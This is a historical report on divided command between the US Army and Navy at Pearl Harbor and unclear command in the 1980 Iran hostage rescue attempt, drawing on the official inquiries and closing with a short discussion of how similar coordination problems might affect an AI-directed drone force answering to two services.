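# Divided operational command at Pearl Harbor and Desert One, and what it implies for AI-operated forces

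## Unity of command, and the two operations in outline

Unity of command is the military principle that one commander should have authority over all the forces assigned to a task, whatever service they come from. Armed forces have often done without it. This report is about what goes wrong when several authorities direct one force, and whether the same problems would arise if AI systems did most of the work. Much of the evidence comes from two American failures. In December 1941 the Army and the Navy shared the defence of Hawaii with no common commander there, and Japan surprised them both. In April 1980 a force from four services set out to free American hostages in Tehran. It had a single commander, but the lines of authority beneath him were unclear, and it got no further than a refuelling stop in the desert.

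### The attack and the rescue attempt

At 7:55 on the morning of Sunday 7 December 1941, more than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked the island of Oahu and the American Pacific Fleet at its base there, Pearl Harbor. The two countries were at peace, and their diplomats were still talking in Washington. The Army in Hawaii, under Lieutenant General Walter Short, was responsible for defending the fleet, while the fleet, under Admiral Husband Kimmel, was preparing for offensive operations against Japan. Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) counted 3,435 American casualties in less than two hours, and 188 aircraft, eight battleships and seven other vessels lost or severely damaged. The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review of how the government had treated the two commanders,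 gives 2,403 dead and 1,178 wounded, 146 more in total. Japan lost 29 aircraft and fewer than 100 men, and its carriers withdrew without the Americans finding them.

The second operation began with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. After five and a half months of planning, eight RH-53D helicopters left the carrier Nimitz on the evening of 24 April 1980 to fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and in the dark, to a strip of Iranian desert that the planners called Desert One. C-130 transport aircraft flew there by another route with fuel and the ground rescue force, which the helicopters were to carry onward. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor-blade failure. Another turned back in a dust cloud with failed instruments, and a third arrived with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair there. That left five working helicopters, and the plan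 required six, so the commander called off the mission with the President's agreement. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter moving aside so that another could refuel struck a C-130, and eight crew members died in the fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), the work of six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, attributed the abort directly to an unexpected rate of helicopter failure and poor visibility on the route. Neither is a fault of command, so the rescue needs to be used cautiously as evidence about command.

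### Two services that met only in the President

The United States had no single defence department in 1941. The Army belonged to the War Department and the ships to the Navy Department. Each department reported directly to the President, and according to the Department of Defense review, only he could ensure that they worked together. They remained separate until 1947. There was a Joint Army-Navy Board, but the Army historian Kirkpatrick (1991) calls it largely advisory in *Joint Planning for Operation Torch*, a study of how the services planned the 1942 invasion of North Africa. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the board only in February 1942, two months after the attack.

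In 1927 the board had drafted *Joint Action of the Army and the Navy*, a manual for operations involving both services, and it updated the manual in 1935. Kirkpatrick describes two methods of coordination in it. Under mutual cooperation, the Army and Navy commanders coordinated by agreement, and neither could order the other. Each service wrote its own plan and trained its own people, and the two efforts came together at the point of attack. Under unity of command, one officer, from either service, had authority and responsibility for the whole operation. The board assumed that cooperation would be the normal method.

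Even under unity of command, the commander's authority had limits on paper. Under the manual's second chapter, *Principles Governing Coordination of Operations of the Army and of the Navy*, he could set missions for both services, form task forces from them and control their action towards the common mission. He could not tell the other service how to carry out a mission that belonged to it alone, and he had no authority over its discipline or administration. A weaker form, limited unity of command, let him assign the other service its mission but not control how it carried that mission out. The 1935 text prescribes these two forms for joint operations and reserves cooperation for cases where the services operate independently. That fits awkwardly with Kirkpatrick's account of cooperation as the norm. Neither service much liked what the chapter said, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

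They had some reason to dislike the chapter. It gave the lead to whichever service had "paramount interest", meaning the one whose operations mattered more to the joint mission. When an enemy approached the coast, the Navy led until it was apparent that the enemy meant to attack a target on shore, and then the Army took over. So command could change hands in the middle of a battle, and both commanders had to agree on what the enemy intended. In March 1938 Admiral William Leahy, the Chief of Naval Operations, told the Army that the provisions on command had a doubtful legal basis, and that it was "unlikely that two commanders will agree as to the intention of the enemy". He preferred the Navy's own regulation, which barred naval officers from taking command of Army forces ashore and Army officers from taking command of a ship. Colonel Sherman Miles, who assessed the letter for the Army's planners,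 did not dispute it. "It is an agreement on which we do not agree," he wrote of the chapter, in a memorandum that Kirkpatrick quotes, and he advised the Army to support cooperation between equals as the normal rule.

Hawaii followed that preference. The *Joint Coastal Frontier Defense Plan*, the local agreement between the Army's Hawaiian Department and the Navy's Fourteenth Naval District, states that coordination "will be by mutual cooperation". Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes the Army's own board of inquiry as later holding that Hawaii could not have had unity of command until Washington had it. This seems a little too strong. The 1935 chapter already said that the President could appoint one officer over both services, so on paper he could have unified the command in Hawaii with a single decision. But he would have had to do so against the settled wishes of both departments, and Leahy,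 for one, doubted that the law allowed it.

### Divided command and unclear command

Hawaii is a case of divided command, in which two or more authorities direct forces that share one task and no one on the spot can settle their differences. The rescue force is a case of unclear command, in which there is a single commander but his subordinates do not know which of them may give which orders. The two are easy to confuse because both leave people unsure who was in charge.

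The two operations differed in whether one commander could settle a dispute within the force. If Kimmel and Short had disagreed about air patrols at Pearl Harbor, no officer in Hawaii could have decided the matter, and it would have had to go up two separate chains of command to the President. The rescuers at Desert One belonged to a joint task force, a temporary force drawn from several services under one commander, who could be reached by radio to settle any dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report found clear lines of authority from the President down to that commander. Below him, some of the channels of command were only implied.

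The two faults also need different fixes. Only someone with the power to put one service's forces under the other's officer can fix divided command, and in 1941 that was the President. Unclear command should be easier to fix, because the authority already exists and people only have to learn who holds it. A commander can write down the chain of command, brief everyone on it and mark the people who may give orders, for example with armbands, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff report suggested. Evidence about one fault therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Desert One, for example, does not show that a force needs a single commander, because the force there had one.

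Divided and unclear command can occur together, as they did in Hawaii. Command was divided between the Army and the Navy, and responsibility within the Navy's half was also unclear. According to Time, the Army's board complained that the Army had trouble working out which of three naval officers was responsible for what.

Coalitions have also had trouble with divided command. *Unity of Command or Unity of Effort*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how French, British and American commanders struggled in the First World War without one commander over them, and connects the later post of Supreme Allied Commander with that experience. The title distinguishes unity of command from unity of effort, which means that everyone works towards the same end. Mutual cooperation, the American rule before Pearl Harbor, was an attempt to achieve unity of effort without putting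 anyone in command.

### Five costs

Confused authority can do harm in several ways. A trip that two schools run together can illustrate five of them, and each has a counterpart, or a near counterpart, at Pearl Harbor or Desert One.

A coverage gap is a necessary task that nobody performs because each party assumes another is doing it. On a joint school trip, for example, the teachers from each school might assume that the others are counting the children back on to the coach. In Hawaii, the gap was in long-range air patrols. Short assumed that the Navy was flying them. According to Time, the Navy did not tell him otherwise, and he did not check.

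Unshared information means facts that one part of a force has and another part needs but does not receive. Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but according to the Department of Defense review, he did not tell Short. Over Iran, the pilot who turned back in the dust was about 25 minutes from clear air. The crew of the leading C-130 knew this, and the pilot said afterwards that he would probably have gone on if he had known it too. The crew did not tell him because of operations security, the practice of restricting information and radio traffic so that an enemy cannot learn of an operation. A force under a single, clearly designated commander might have withheld the same information, so missing information is not by itself a sign of bad command arrangements.

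Unrecognised authority causes people to delay or doubt an order because they cannot tell whether the sender is entitled to give it. At Desert One, some of the helicopter pilots did not know the men telling them to leave their aircraft and board the transports, and had to establish who those men were before obeying. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report judged that better control at the site would have made the operation run more smoothly but would not have changed its outcome.

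Without joint rehearsal, the parts of a force practise separately but never all together. The rescue planners tested the desert refuelling on 13 and 14 April with two C-130s and four helicopters, fewer of each than gathered at Desert One. The whole force never rehearsed the final plan together. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, a full rehearsal would probably have exposed the weaknesses in command. If so, the lack of joint rehearsal is especially important because it hides the other problems of divided command until the operation itself.

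A principal is a person or body entitled to give an agent instructions and hold it to account. Orders conflict when different principals give instructions that nobody could obey all at once, as when one teacher tells a school group to wait at the gate while another tells it to start for the coach. Neither operation offers a plain case of this. The nearest is the warning Short received on 27 November 1941, in which the War Department ordered reconnaissance and other measures but also cautioned him against alarming the civilian population. Those instructions were hard to reconcile, but they came from a single principal, so they weren't conflicting orders in this sense.

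### A force with AI systems in it

An AI-operated force is a military force in which AI systems handle routine decisions and movements under human principals. Suppose a country keeps two hundred patrol drones on a stretch of coast with a naval base and an airfield. One AI system assigns their routes, recalls them to recharge and flags sightings that deserve a second look. The navy may instruct it to follow ships, and the air force may instruct it to watch the approaches to the airfield. One night both services want the same forty drones. If no officer below the defence minister can decide which service gets them, command of the drones is divided. If there is a joint commander, but the system has no reliable record of which officers may give orders on his behalf, command is unclear.

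All five problems are conceivable here. Each service might assume the other had asked for cover of the northern approach, and the system might hold a report from one service that the other needed but wasn't permitted to see. It is an open question whether such failures would happen more or less often than they do among people.

The example also differs from Hawaii, where each soldier and sailor obeyed only one service and the worst failures were in coordination between the services. The drone fleet takes instructions from two services at once, so when they disagree, one system receives incompatible instructions. Conflicting orders, which the two historical cases barely illustrate, may therefore matter more in such a force than they did in 1941 or 1980. Hawaii would be a closer match if each service had its own fleet and software.

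No AI-operated force answering to several principals is publicly known to have fought. Every claim about how one would behave is therefore an inference from human operations, experiments on AI agents, or automated weapons that do some of what such a force would do. The human cases need particular care because some of their failures had as much to do with the people involved as with the division of authority. At Desert One, engine noise made it difficult to talk or use the radio, and the men could barely recognise one another in the dark. At Pearl Harbor, Kimmel and Short were on cordial terms, and each felt it improper to ask about the other's professional business.

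## What the Pearl Harbor inquiries recorded about Army and Navy command in Hawaii

By the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's count, the American government examined the attack at least ten times, and four of those inquiries provide most of the evidence on command. President Roosevelt appointed the first, a commission under the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, eleven days after the attack. It reported on 23 January 1942, and within a week the U.S. Senate (1942) ordered the report printed. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, made up of generals, and the Navy Court of Inquiry, made up of admirals, followed in 1944. After the war the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) took evidence again and printed all three earlier reports in its record. The four inquiries agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether Kimmel and Short consulted each other properly and which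 service was supposed to protect the harbour.

### Four officers and one harbour

Short had the ground troops, the coastal and anti-aircraft guns, the radar and the Hawaiian Air Force to protect the base. Kimmel's fleet used the base but was supposed to be free to leave it.

Rear Admiral Claude Bloch commanded the Fourteenth Naval District, the Navy's shore organisation in Hawaii. He answered directly to the Navy Department in Washington as head of the district, and to Kimmel as an officer of the fleet for whatever duties Kimmel gave him. One of those duties was helping the Army to protect Pearl Harbor, for which his title was Naval Base Defense Officer. Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger commanded Patrol Wing Two, the fleet's long-range patrol aircraft. Kimmel put him under Bloch's orders for the defence of the base, so Bellinger also became Commander Naval Base Defense Air Force while remaining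 an air officer of the fleet. According to Time, he held six posts in all.

The Roberts Commission found that Short could properly discuss defence measures with either Kimmel or Bloch. The Army Board, in a passage that Time quoted, compared the three admirals to the shells in a shell game, one of them hiding "the pea of performance and responsibility". The Navy Court considered the line of responsibility clear, because Bloch answered only to Kimmel for the defence of the harbour.

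Both descriptions can be true. The naval ranks were clear, but Bloch had to help defend the base without any patrol planes of his own. Bellinger had the aircraft, and only Kimmel could release them from fleet work. An Army officer who wanted more patrols could sensibly have asked Bloch, as the admiral in charge of base defence, but Bloch could not have provided them.

Command was also divided within the Army, on a smaller scale. Major General Frederick Martin ran the Hawaiian Air Force under Short. Kuborn (1991), writing for the history office of the Pacific Air Forces, notes that Martin controlled the airfields but not the anti-aircraft units assigned to defend them. Martin was also due to run the island's air defence centre, while Short kept control of the radar units that supplied it with information. Short commanded everyone involved and could have changed these arrangements with an order,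 but nobody in Hawaii had that authority over both the Army and the Navy.

### The defence plan and the air agreement

Short and Bloch drew up the Joint Coastal Frontier Defense Plan, with Bloch acting under Kimmel's direction. The plan adopted mutual cooperation and divided the work of watching for an enemy. The Army was to patrol the air around Oahu out to about 20 miles, and the Navy was to search the ocean out to 700 or 800 miles. Neither duty applied until the War and Navy Departments ordered the plan into effect or the local commanders agreed to activate it in an emergency, under a threat of hostile action or once war had begun.

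On 28 March 1941 Short and Bloch added an agreement on sharing aircraft. When they judged the threat of attack imminent enough, each would prepare to lend the other whatever aircraft the circumstances warranted. Command would then depend on the mission. The Navy would direct long-distance searches and joint attacks on enemy ships, along with any Army bombers that took part. The Army would direct the air defence of Oahu, along with any naval fighters that took part. Martin and Bellinger agreed on detailed plans on 31 March.

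This was better than plain mutual cooperation because each mission would have had one commander. It still relied on goodwill, because each service decided for itself how many aircraft it could spare and, without an order from Washington, both had to agree that the emergency had come. The Navy Court called the detailed plans complete and sound in concept, but found a basic defect in their dependence on aircraft that belonged to the fleet. It also observed that the plans could work only if somebody knew in advance, within narrow limits of time, that an attack was coming. This requirement was nearly circular for the long-distance search, which was meant to find out whether an enemy was coming but would get its extra aircraft under the agreement only after the commanders already thought so.

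In October 1941 Kimmel made a serious argument for keeping the fleet out of local defence. Bloch had asked Washington for small anti-submarine craft and two squadrons of patrol aircraft. Kimmel supported the request and warned the Navy Department not to assume that he could lend ships from the fleet instead. He wrote that a fleet that had to give up its light forces to guard its own base was "in a real sense, no fleet at all". His predecessor, Admiral James Richardson, had likewise wanted local defences strong enough to work whether or not the fleet was in port. A single commander responsible for Hawaii and in control of the fleet's destroyers and patrol planes might well have kept too many of them at home.

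But the argument depends on the local defender having enough forces of his own. Bloch reported that in the previous year he had received only one old gunboat and vessels to tend the harbour nets.

It is unclear how well the services had practised the arrangements. The Roberts Commission found that they held frequent joint drills and exercises during 1941. The Army Board objected that agreements which took effect only in an actual emergency would come too late, without previous practice or an organised staff. Both may be right, since forces can drill together without rehearsing the decision to activate the plan. That decision was never made, which, according to Time, the Army Board considered the inherent weakness of both the plan and the air agreement.

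### Distant air reconnaissance

The plan assigned long-range searches to the Navy, and Bloch was to carry them out if Kimmel ordered them. Bloch had warned Washington on 30 December 1940 that he had no aircraft for such searches and that the Army's bombers in Hawaii were too few and of the wrong type.

His letter got attention. On 24 January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy told the Secretary of War that a war with Japan might begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base at Pearl Harbor. He ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with aerial bombing first and aerial torpedoes second, ahead of sabotage and submarines. He asked for joint plans and exercises against an air raid, and the Secretary of War agreed. Kimmel, Short and Bloch all received copies of the correspondence. But Bloch never received any patrol planes, and on 25 November 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief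 of Naval Operations, replied that there were none to assign.

Most of the aircraft that could search belonged to the fleet, which had 69 patrol planes in Hawaii. The Army had six suitable bombers. Kimmel was using the patrol planes to cover the waters where his ships trained. After consulting experienced officers, he ordered that no routine long-range reconnaissance be flown, and he took full responsibility for the order. The Navy Court thought he was right because continual searching would have worn out the planes and crews in a few days and interrupted the fleet's preparations for war. It also thought he had too few planes for a full daily search, but the Roberts Commission believed the available aircraft could have given some security.

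Kimmel had decided against a Navy search of the distant approaches and knew that nobody was regularly watching them, but Short did not know this. The case differs slightly from that of the two groups of teachers who each think the other is counting the children, because only Short was mistaken. The gap in coverage lasted partly because this information wasn't shared. Kimmel could have corrected Short's belief with a sentence, but that would not have put any planes in the air. Short could then have asked Kimmel for patrols or complained to Washington, but he couldn't have ordered them himself.

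Kimmel made a similar mistake about the Army, assuming that it was operating its radar fully. Short had ordered the radar to run only from 4 to 7 each morning, and the sets were otherwise used only for training. The Roberts Commission found that the Army had enough partly trained men to run the system around the clock. The Army was also not flying the 20-mile patrol around Oahu. Training flights circled the island from about eight in the morning on weekdays, but there were none on Sunday 7 December. Neither commander asked the other what he was doing to keep watch.

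Short's mistaken belief that the Navy was searching contributed to his choice of alert level, but it was not the only reason. When General Frank of the Army Board asked how he had chosen the level, Short agreed that he had relied partly on his faith in naval operations and on naval opinion. The exchange appears in *Critical Period*, the chapter of the Board's report on the ten weeks before the attack. Short also said that the War Department had seemed to expect nothing worse than sabotage, and that a higher alert would have disrupted aircrew training and the ferrying of aircraft to the Philippines.

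### The warnings of 27 November

Washington had sent warnings in October and on 24 November. On 27 November, when the talks with Japan appeared to be over, the War and Navy Departments each wrote to their own commander in Hawaii.

The Navy told Kimmel to consider its message "a war warning". It predicted an aggressive Japanese move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula or Borneo, and ordered an "appropriate defensive deployment". The Army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, but did not use the phrase "war warning". It asked him to let Japan commit the first overt act, and directed him to undertake whatever reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary, without alarming the public, and to report what he had done.

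The two chains of command had thus issued different instructions. The explicit order to carry out reconnaissance went to Short, although the local plan assigned distant search to the Navy and the fleet had nearly all the suitable aircraft. Stark repeated the substance of the Army's message to Kimmel within two days. However, neither department told the two men jointly to put their defence plan into effect, although the departments had the power to do so.

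Short passed on the substance of his message to Kimmel, and a naval liaison officer delivered Kimmel's to Short's headquarters, although Short told the Roberts Commission that he had no independent memory of seeing it. But the commanders responded separately. Within an hour Short had ordered his lowest alert, against sabotage. Kimmel strengthened the outposts to the south and west of Hawaii. He also exceeded his authority by ordering his ships to attack any Japanese submarine in the waters around Oahu. Bloch gathered the commanders of the destroyers that patrolled inshore and told them that something might happen.

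The inquiries' sharpest factual disagreement is over whether Kimmel and Short discussed what the warnings meant. The Roberts Commission found that they did not confer about this after 27 November, that neither told the other specifically what he was doing, and that neither asked. The Navy Court found that Kimmel discussed the war warning with Short, Bloch and his own staff the morning after it came, and that he and Short always conferred when either received a message bearing on Japan.

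Kimmel and Short met on 27 November and on 1, 2 and 3 December to discuss whether Army troops and planes should replace the Marines on Wake and Midway, two island outposts to the west. At one of these meetings, in Short's presence, Kimmel asked his war plans officer, Captain McMorris, how likely a surprise air attack on Oahu was. Short remembered McMorris answering that there was no probability of one, and McMorris remembered saying that the Japanese would never attack in that way. These meetings are consistent with both the Court's picture of frequent and friendly consultation and the Commission's finding that the two commanders never settled what each of them would do.

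Short replied to Washington, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." The commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast had received similar messages, and all reported stronger measures. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the head of the Army's War Plans Division both initialled Short's reply. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, initialled the reply from the Philippines, which lay on top of Short's in the file, but Short's had only the rubber stamp of Marshall's office. Marshall told the Army Board that he could not remember Short's reply, though he supposed that he had seen it. The Board found no sign that anyone had questioned Short's choice.

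Short took the silence for approval. He told the Board that he was "a hundred percent convinced" that the War Department agreed with him. A message from Washington on 28 November, which dealt with sabotage, strengthened that impression. This misunderstanding arose entirely within the Army. The chain of command was clear, but the officers at the top still failed to notice that Short had done much less than they wanted.

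The division between the services did affect some of what came next. On 3, 4 and 6 December the Navy Department sent Kimmel messages about Japanese consulates and American outposts destroying their codes, which governments do when they expect war. The Army Board concluded that the messages evidently never reached Short. According to a secret report by the Board, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack later printed, the Navy in Washington also objected to the Army sending its commanders such intelligence without naval authority.

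### Alert levels

The two services numbered their states of readiness in opposite directions. The Navy Court gave these definitions:

| Number | Army alert | Navy condition of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defence against sabotage and uprisings, with no threat from outside | Whole crew at battle stations, action imminent |
| 2 | Security against submarines and aircraft as well | Half the armament ready to open fire at once |
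| 3 | Troops occupy all field positions | Part of the secondary and anti-aircraft guns ready, in case of a surprise encounter |

On 7 December the Army was at Number 1 and the ships in harbour were at a somewhat strengthened Number 3, so both were at or near the bottom of their scales. A naval officer who heard that the Army had gone to Number 1 could easily have thought it was ready for battle. The Court pointed out the difference between the scales but named no one it had misled. The difference is better treated as a hazard the services had left in place than as an established cause of the disaster.

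The Army's alert against sabotage left its planes an easy target for an air raid. Short's airmen parked them close together so that sentries could watch them, and the planes needed four hours' notice to fly.

Each commander had concentrated on a danger that his own service would have to handle. Short worried about sabotage on land, and Kimmel thought a surprise attack would most likely come from submarines. In January, the Secretary of the Navy's list of dangers had ranked both below an air attack, the danger that most required the two services to act together. The Roberts Commission found that by November the senior officers of both services in Hawaii put the chance of an air raid at practically nil. A single commander with the same advisers could have made the same error of judgement.

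### The morning of 7 December

At 6:30 a naval supply ship, the Antares, sighted a suspicious object in the prohibited area off Pearl Harbor. The object was a small submarine, which the destroyer Ward and a naval patrol plane sank between 6:33 and 6:45. The Ward's report reached the watch officer at the naval base at 7:12. These times come from the Roberts Commission. The Navy Court put the sinking only about 20 minutes before the air attack, which would be after the Ward's report arrived, so the Commission's times look more reliable.

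The watch officer told Bloch's chief of staff, and the Navy sent another destroyer to investigate. According to an account in the record of the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, Bloch wondered whether this might be the start of an attack, but dismissed the thought because there had been several recent reports of submarines. The Navy issued no alert. The Army Board recorded that nobody told Short.

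Meanwhile, the Army received its own warning from a mobile radar at Opana, in the north of Oahu, operated by two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott. They should have shut down at 7:00, but the truck to take them to breakfast had not come, and Lockard kept the set running to let Elliott practise. Shortly after seven they detected an unusually large group of aircraft about 136 miles away, approaching from the north. Lockard checked his equipment and telephoned the Army's Information Center, which was supposed to gather and interpret radar reports.

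Lieutenant Kermit Tyler took the call, at 7:15 by the Navy Court's account and 7:20 by the Roberts Commission's. He was the only officer at the centre, where he had been on duty only once before. He had received no instruction in his duties and was there that morning to learn by watching. He had heard indirectly that American B-17 bombers were flying in from California, assumed that the reported aircraft were those bombers, and took no action. Lockard and Elliott kept tracking the planes until they lost them about 20 miles from the island.

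Tyler's assumption was wrong, but he had little to check it against, because the centre had no way to keep track of aircraft near Oahu or tell friendly from hostile. The Army had asked the Navy for six officers to serve there permanently, but Kimmel had none to spare. He lent an adviser, Commander W. G. Taylor, who knew the British warning system. On 24 November Taylor met officers of both services to list what the centre still lacked. They sent the list to the Army officers responsible, but the improvements were not in place by 7 December.

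The missing naval officers were only partly to blame, because much of the failure to communicate lay within the Army. The B-17s were Army planes, and the Army's own centre had no proper arrangement for knowing where they were. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that the Joint Committee used the Opana radar plot as evidence of a failure to communicate military intelligence.

The Army and Navy each received a warning before the bombs began to fall at 7:55, but they had no procedure for combining the two. At 7:12 the Navy's base headquarters learned that a destroyer had sunk a submarine at the harbour entrance. Within eight minutes the Army's Information Center learned that a large formation of aircraft was approaching. Each report had an innocent explanation when considered alone, and in each case an officer accepted it. No officer had both reports, which together would have made the innocent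 explanations harder to believe.

At noon in Washington (6:30 a.m. in Honolulu), Marshall prepared one more warning, indicating that relations with Japan were about to break down. The message was for both services and included instructions to inform the naval authorities. It reached a commercial telegraph office in Honolulu at 7:33, and Short received the decoded text that afternoon. The Navy Court estimated that a telephone call in plain language could have given Hawaii the information about two hours before the attack. The delay occurred in transmission, and Marshall and Stark had consulted each other before the message was sent.

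The radar record also showed the aircraft coming in from the north, where the Japanese carriers were, but the defenders seem not to have used it to look for them. After the raid, a mistaken report of a carrier to the south made other false sightings more credible, and much of the search went south and south-west. The Roberts Commission does not say whether the officers directing the search had seen the Opana radar track.

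### Why the inquiries disagreed about command

The Roberts Commission made the harshest finding, that each commander had committed a "dereliction of duty" by not consulting the other about the warnings and the measures they called for. It reasoned that when two commanders share a defence by mutual cooperation, their first duty in an emergency is to confer. It concluded that the responsible officials in Washington, including Marshall and Stark, had met their obligations, but criticised the War Department for not answering Short's reports.

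The Commission's instructions help to explain this. Roosevelt had asked whether derelictions or errors by Army or Navy personnel had contributed to the Japanese success. He had not asked whether mutual cooperation was a sound way to defend a naval base. So the Commission took the system as given and judged the two commanders by it, and they had plainly fallen short. It worked fast, hearing 127 witnesses in about five weeks, and because the country was at war, it left secret evidence out of its published report. Its gentler treatment of Washington calls for some caution, because it answered to a President whose departments had sent the warnings.

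The Army and Navy inquiries worked separately through the summer of 1944, dated their reports a day apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about Hawaii. The Navy Court held that the Army was directly responsible for defending the base and that the Navy had only to assist with the means of Bloch's district. Since the district had no aircraft, this came close to saying that the Navy had no duty to provide aircraft for the harbour's defence, even though the joint plan made it responsible for all distant search. The Army Board stressed the tangle of naval posts and the Navy's failure to tell Short that it was not searching.

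Each inquiry found the main confusion in the other service. Officers judging their own service could be expected to lean that way, so their findings against their own side deserve more weight than these. In its secret report, the Army Board wrote that the War Department could have given Short its intelligence or ordered him to a higher alert, but had done neither. The Navy Court found that Stark had failed to show sound judgement in keeping important information from Kimmel. Both inquiries could make these criticisms of Washington partly because they had seen the decoded Japanese messages.

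The Navy Court's view of how Kimmel and Short worked together is harder to accept. It called their relations friendly, cordial and cooperative, and found that each knew enough of the other's measures "for all useful purposes". Nobody seriously disputes the cordiality, but each man was wrong about how the other service was keeping watch, which mattered most against an air attack. The Army Board was more critical of the relationship. According to the summary on The Charlotte News, a website that reprints part of the Board's report, Short had not gone far enough beyond sociability with Kimmel and Bloch.

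The Navy's Court found no serious blame and recommended no further proceedings. Time reported that James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Ernest King, who had succeeded Stark, overruled the Court and declared both Kimmel and Stark unfit for any post requiring superior judgement.

The Joint Committee had the widest scope because, unlike the service inquiries, it could examine both the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii and the two departments above them. Its members were five senators and five representatives. The U.S. Senate Historical Office counts 44 people who testified, including Kimmel and Short. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the Truman administration gave the committee all the relevant classified documents, including the decoded messages. The committee's weakness was party politics, since its six Democrats and four Republicans had an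 obvious reason to differ about how much to blame Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

The committee's members disagreed about blame. The majority faulted Kimmel and Short for errors of judgement, a milder charge than dereliction of duty, and also criticised the Army and Navy departments. A minority report named Roosevelt among those responsible, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The members disagreed much less about the structure of command. When the hearings closed in February 1946, a news story, *Hearings end, Pearl probers to take rest* (1946), predicted that they would unanimously recommend unity of command at outlying posts, even if they disagreed about blame. The final report, in July, recommended it for all military and naval outposts.

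That agreement carries some weight because members who wanted to blame the commanders and members who wanted to blame the President could both support it. But it was a recommendation for the future, not a finding that one commander would have stopped the Japanese. Congress was also already considering whether to merge the Army and the Navy, so the subject was a political issue apart from the attack.

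The Department of Defense's 1995 review described a misunderstanding between Hawaii and Washington that resembles the one between Kimmel and Short. The two commanders were depending on Washington for timely warning if Hawaii became a target. The review found that leaders in Washington seem to have believed the warning of 27 November would make the commanders more vigilant, and did not look closely at what the commanders were doing. Kimmel and Short had no common superior below the President, which may help to explain why nobody corrected their mistakes about each other. But Short and Marshall also misunderstood each other, although they were both in the Army's chain of command.

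## What the 1980 review recorded about command of the Iran rescue force

A single review provides most of the evidence on command of the rescue force. In May 1980, a month after the rescue attempt, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, asked Admiral Holloway and five other senior officers to examine how the armed forces had planned and run the mission. Holloway had led the Navy until 1978. Two of the others came from the Army, two from the Air Force and one from the Marine Corps. Three of the six had retired, and none had taken part in the mission.

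Each of the six officers listed what had troubled him about the operation, and together they reduced the lists to 23 issues. For each issue, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report describes what happened, gives the planners' reasons as the group understood them, and sets out an alternative with its drawbacks. The group classed 11 issues as major, but a major issue had not necessarily affected the result, because the label also covered matters that deserved the closest attention in planning future operations. The officers had agreed to print any dissenting views, but there were none.

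Their agreement across four services makes the findings somewhat more credible, because in 1944 the Army and Navy inquiries into Pearl Harbor had each found the main confusion in the other service. But the group's remit was limited almost entirely to the Defense Department, and it left out the diplomacy of the crisis and did not set out to place blame. It also had to judge the body that had appointed it, so its description of the arrangements from the President through the Joint Chiefs down to the task force commander as "ideal" deserves less trust than its criticism of the levels below.

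The group submitted a top secret report on 23 July 1980. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review, an unclassified version became public on 23 August. The original Joint Chiefs of Staff report, now partly declassified, adds some details about command and radio traffic.

### An improvised chain of command

Within days of the embassy's capture, a small planning cell in the Pentagon was working for General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The cell borrowed parts of the Joint Chiefs' existing contingency plan for using military force against terrorists abroad, including the choice of ground rescue force, but did not adopt the plan's organisation. On 12 November Army Major General James Vaught received orders to form and command a joint task force, and the cell became the core of his staff.

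The planners improvised for two reasons. They thought the Iranians might soon put the hostages on trial or kill them, so they wanted some ability to attempt a rescue almost at once. They also wanted as few people as possible to know. Holloway's group accepted both concerns but disagreed that they justified improvising. The existing plan had its own provisions for restricting information, and the group believed that using it would have given Vaught a quicker start and clearer command relationships, though it admitted that more people would have known about the rescue.

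The public report does not name the officers under Vaught. William Odom, in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memorandum written for the White House that summer, identifies two of them as General Gast of the Air Force and Colonel Pittman of the Marine Corps. Combining the two documents gives this picture of who directed the force:

| Officer | Formal position | Work in practice |
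|---|---|---|
| Vaught, Army | Task force commander and ground component commander | Commanded the whole force and, directly, its ground troops |
| Gast, Air Force | Consultant on Iran, then deputy commander from 12 April | Directed much of the early helicopter preparation |
| Pittman, Marine Corps | None in the task force; he worked in Jones's office | Supervised helicopter training and came to lead the helicopter force |
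| Helicopter detachment commander | Head of the detachment from 9 December | Answered for the crews' flying and welfare, and led the flight to Desert One |
| A senior Air Force officer | Deputy commander and air component commander | Supervised C-130 training, then commanded at the desert site |

A component commander leads one service's share of a joint force. Vaught himself was the component commander for the ground troops, who came from the Army and had a simple chain of command. The C-130 crews answered directly to their own squadron commanders. They also had an air component commander, who mostly supervised and coordinated their training.

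Command was weakest over the helicopters. They were Navy aircraft with Navy and Marine crews, but nobody appointed a naval component commander or gave the detachment the staff of a normal squadron. Instead, three officers each had some claim to direct it.

Pittman had become involved in November, when the Joint Staff's director of operations told him to look over the helicopter plans. He assessed the crews, arranged for more experienced pilots and planned the unit's move to a training site in the western desert. This work implied that he was in charge of the helicopters, and he believed he was. Vaught may have thought otherwise. During the first two months of training, Vaught gave much, and possibly all, of his direction on the helicopters through Gast, whom others took to be an adviser on Iran. The detachment commander was responsible for training his crews to fly in ways that no helicopter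 force had managed before.

By mid-January Pittman had become the leader of the helicopter force, because nobody had appointed anyone else. He began attending Vaught's planning meetings only then, at his own request.

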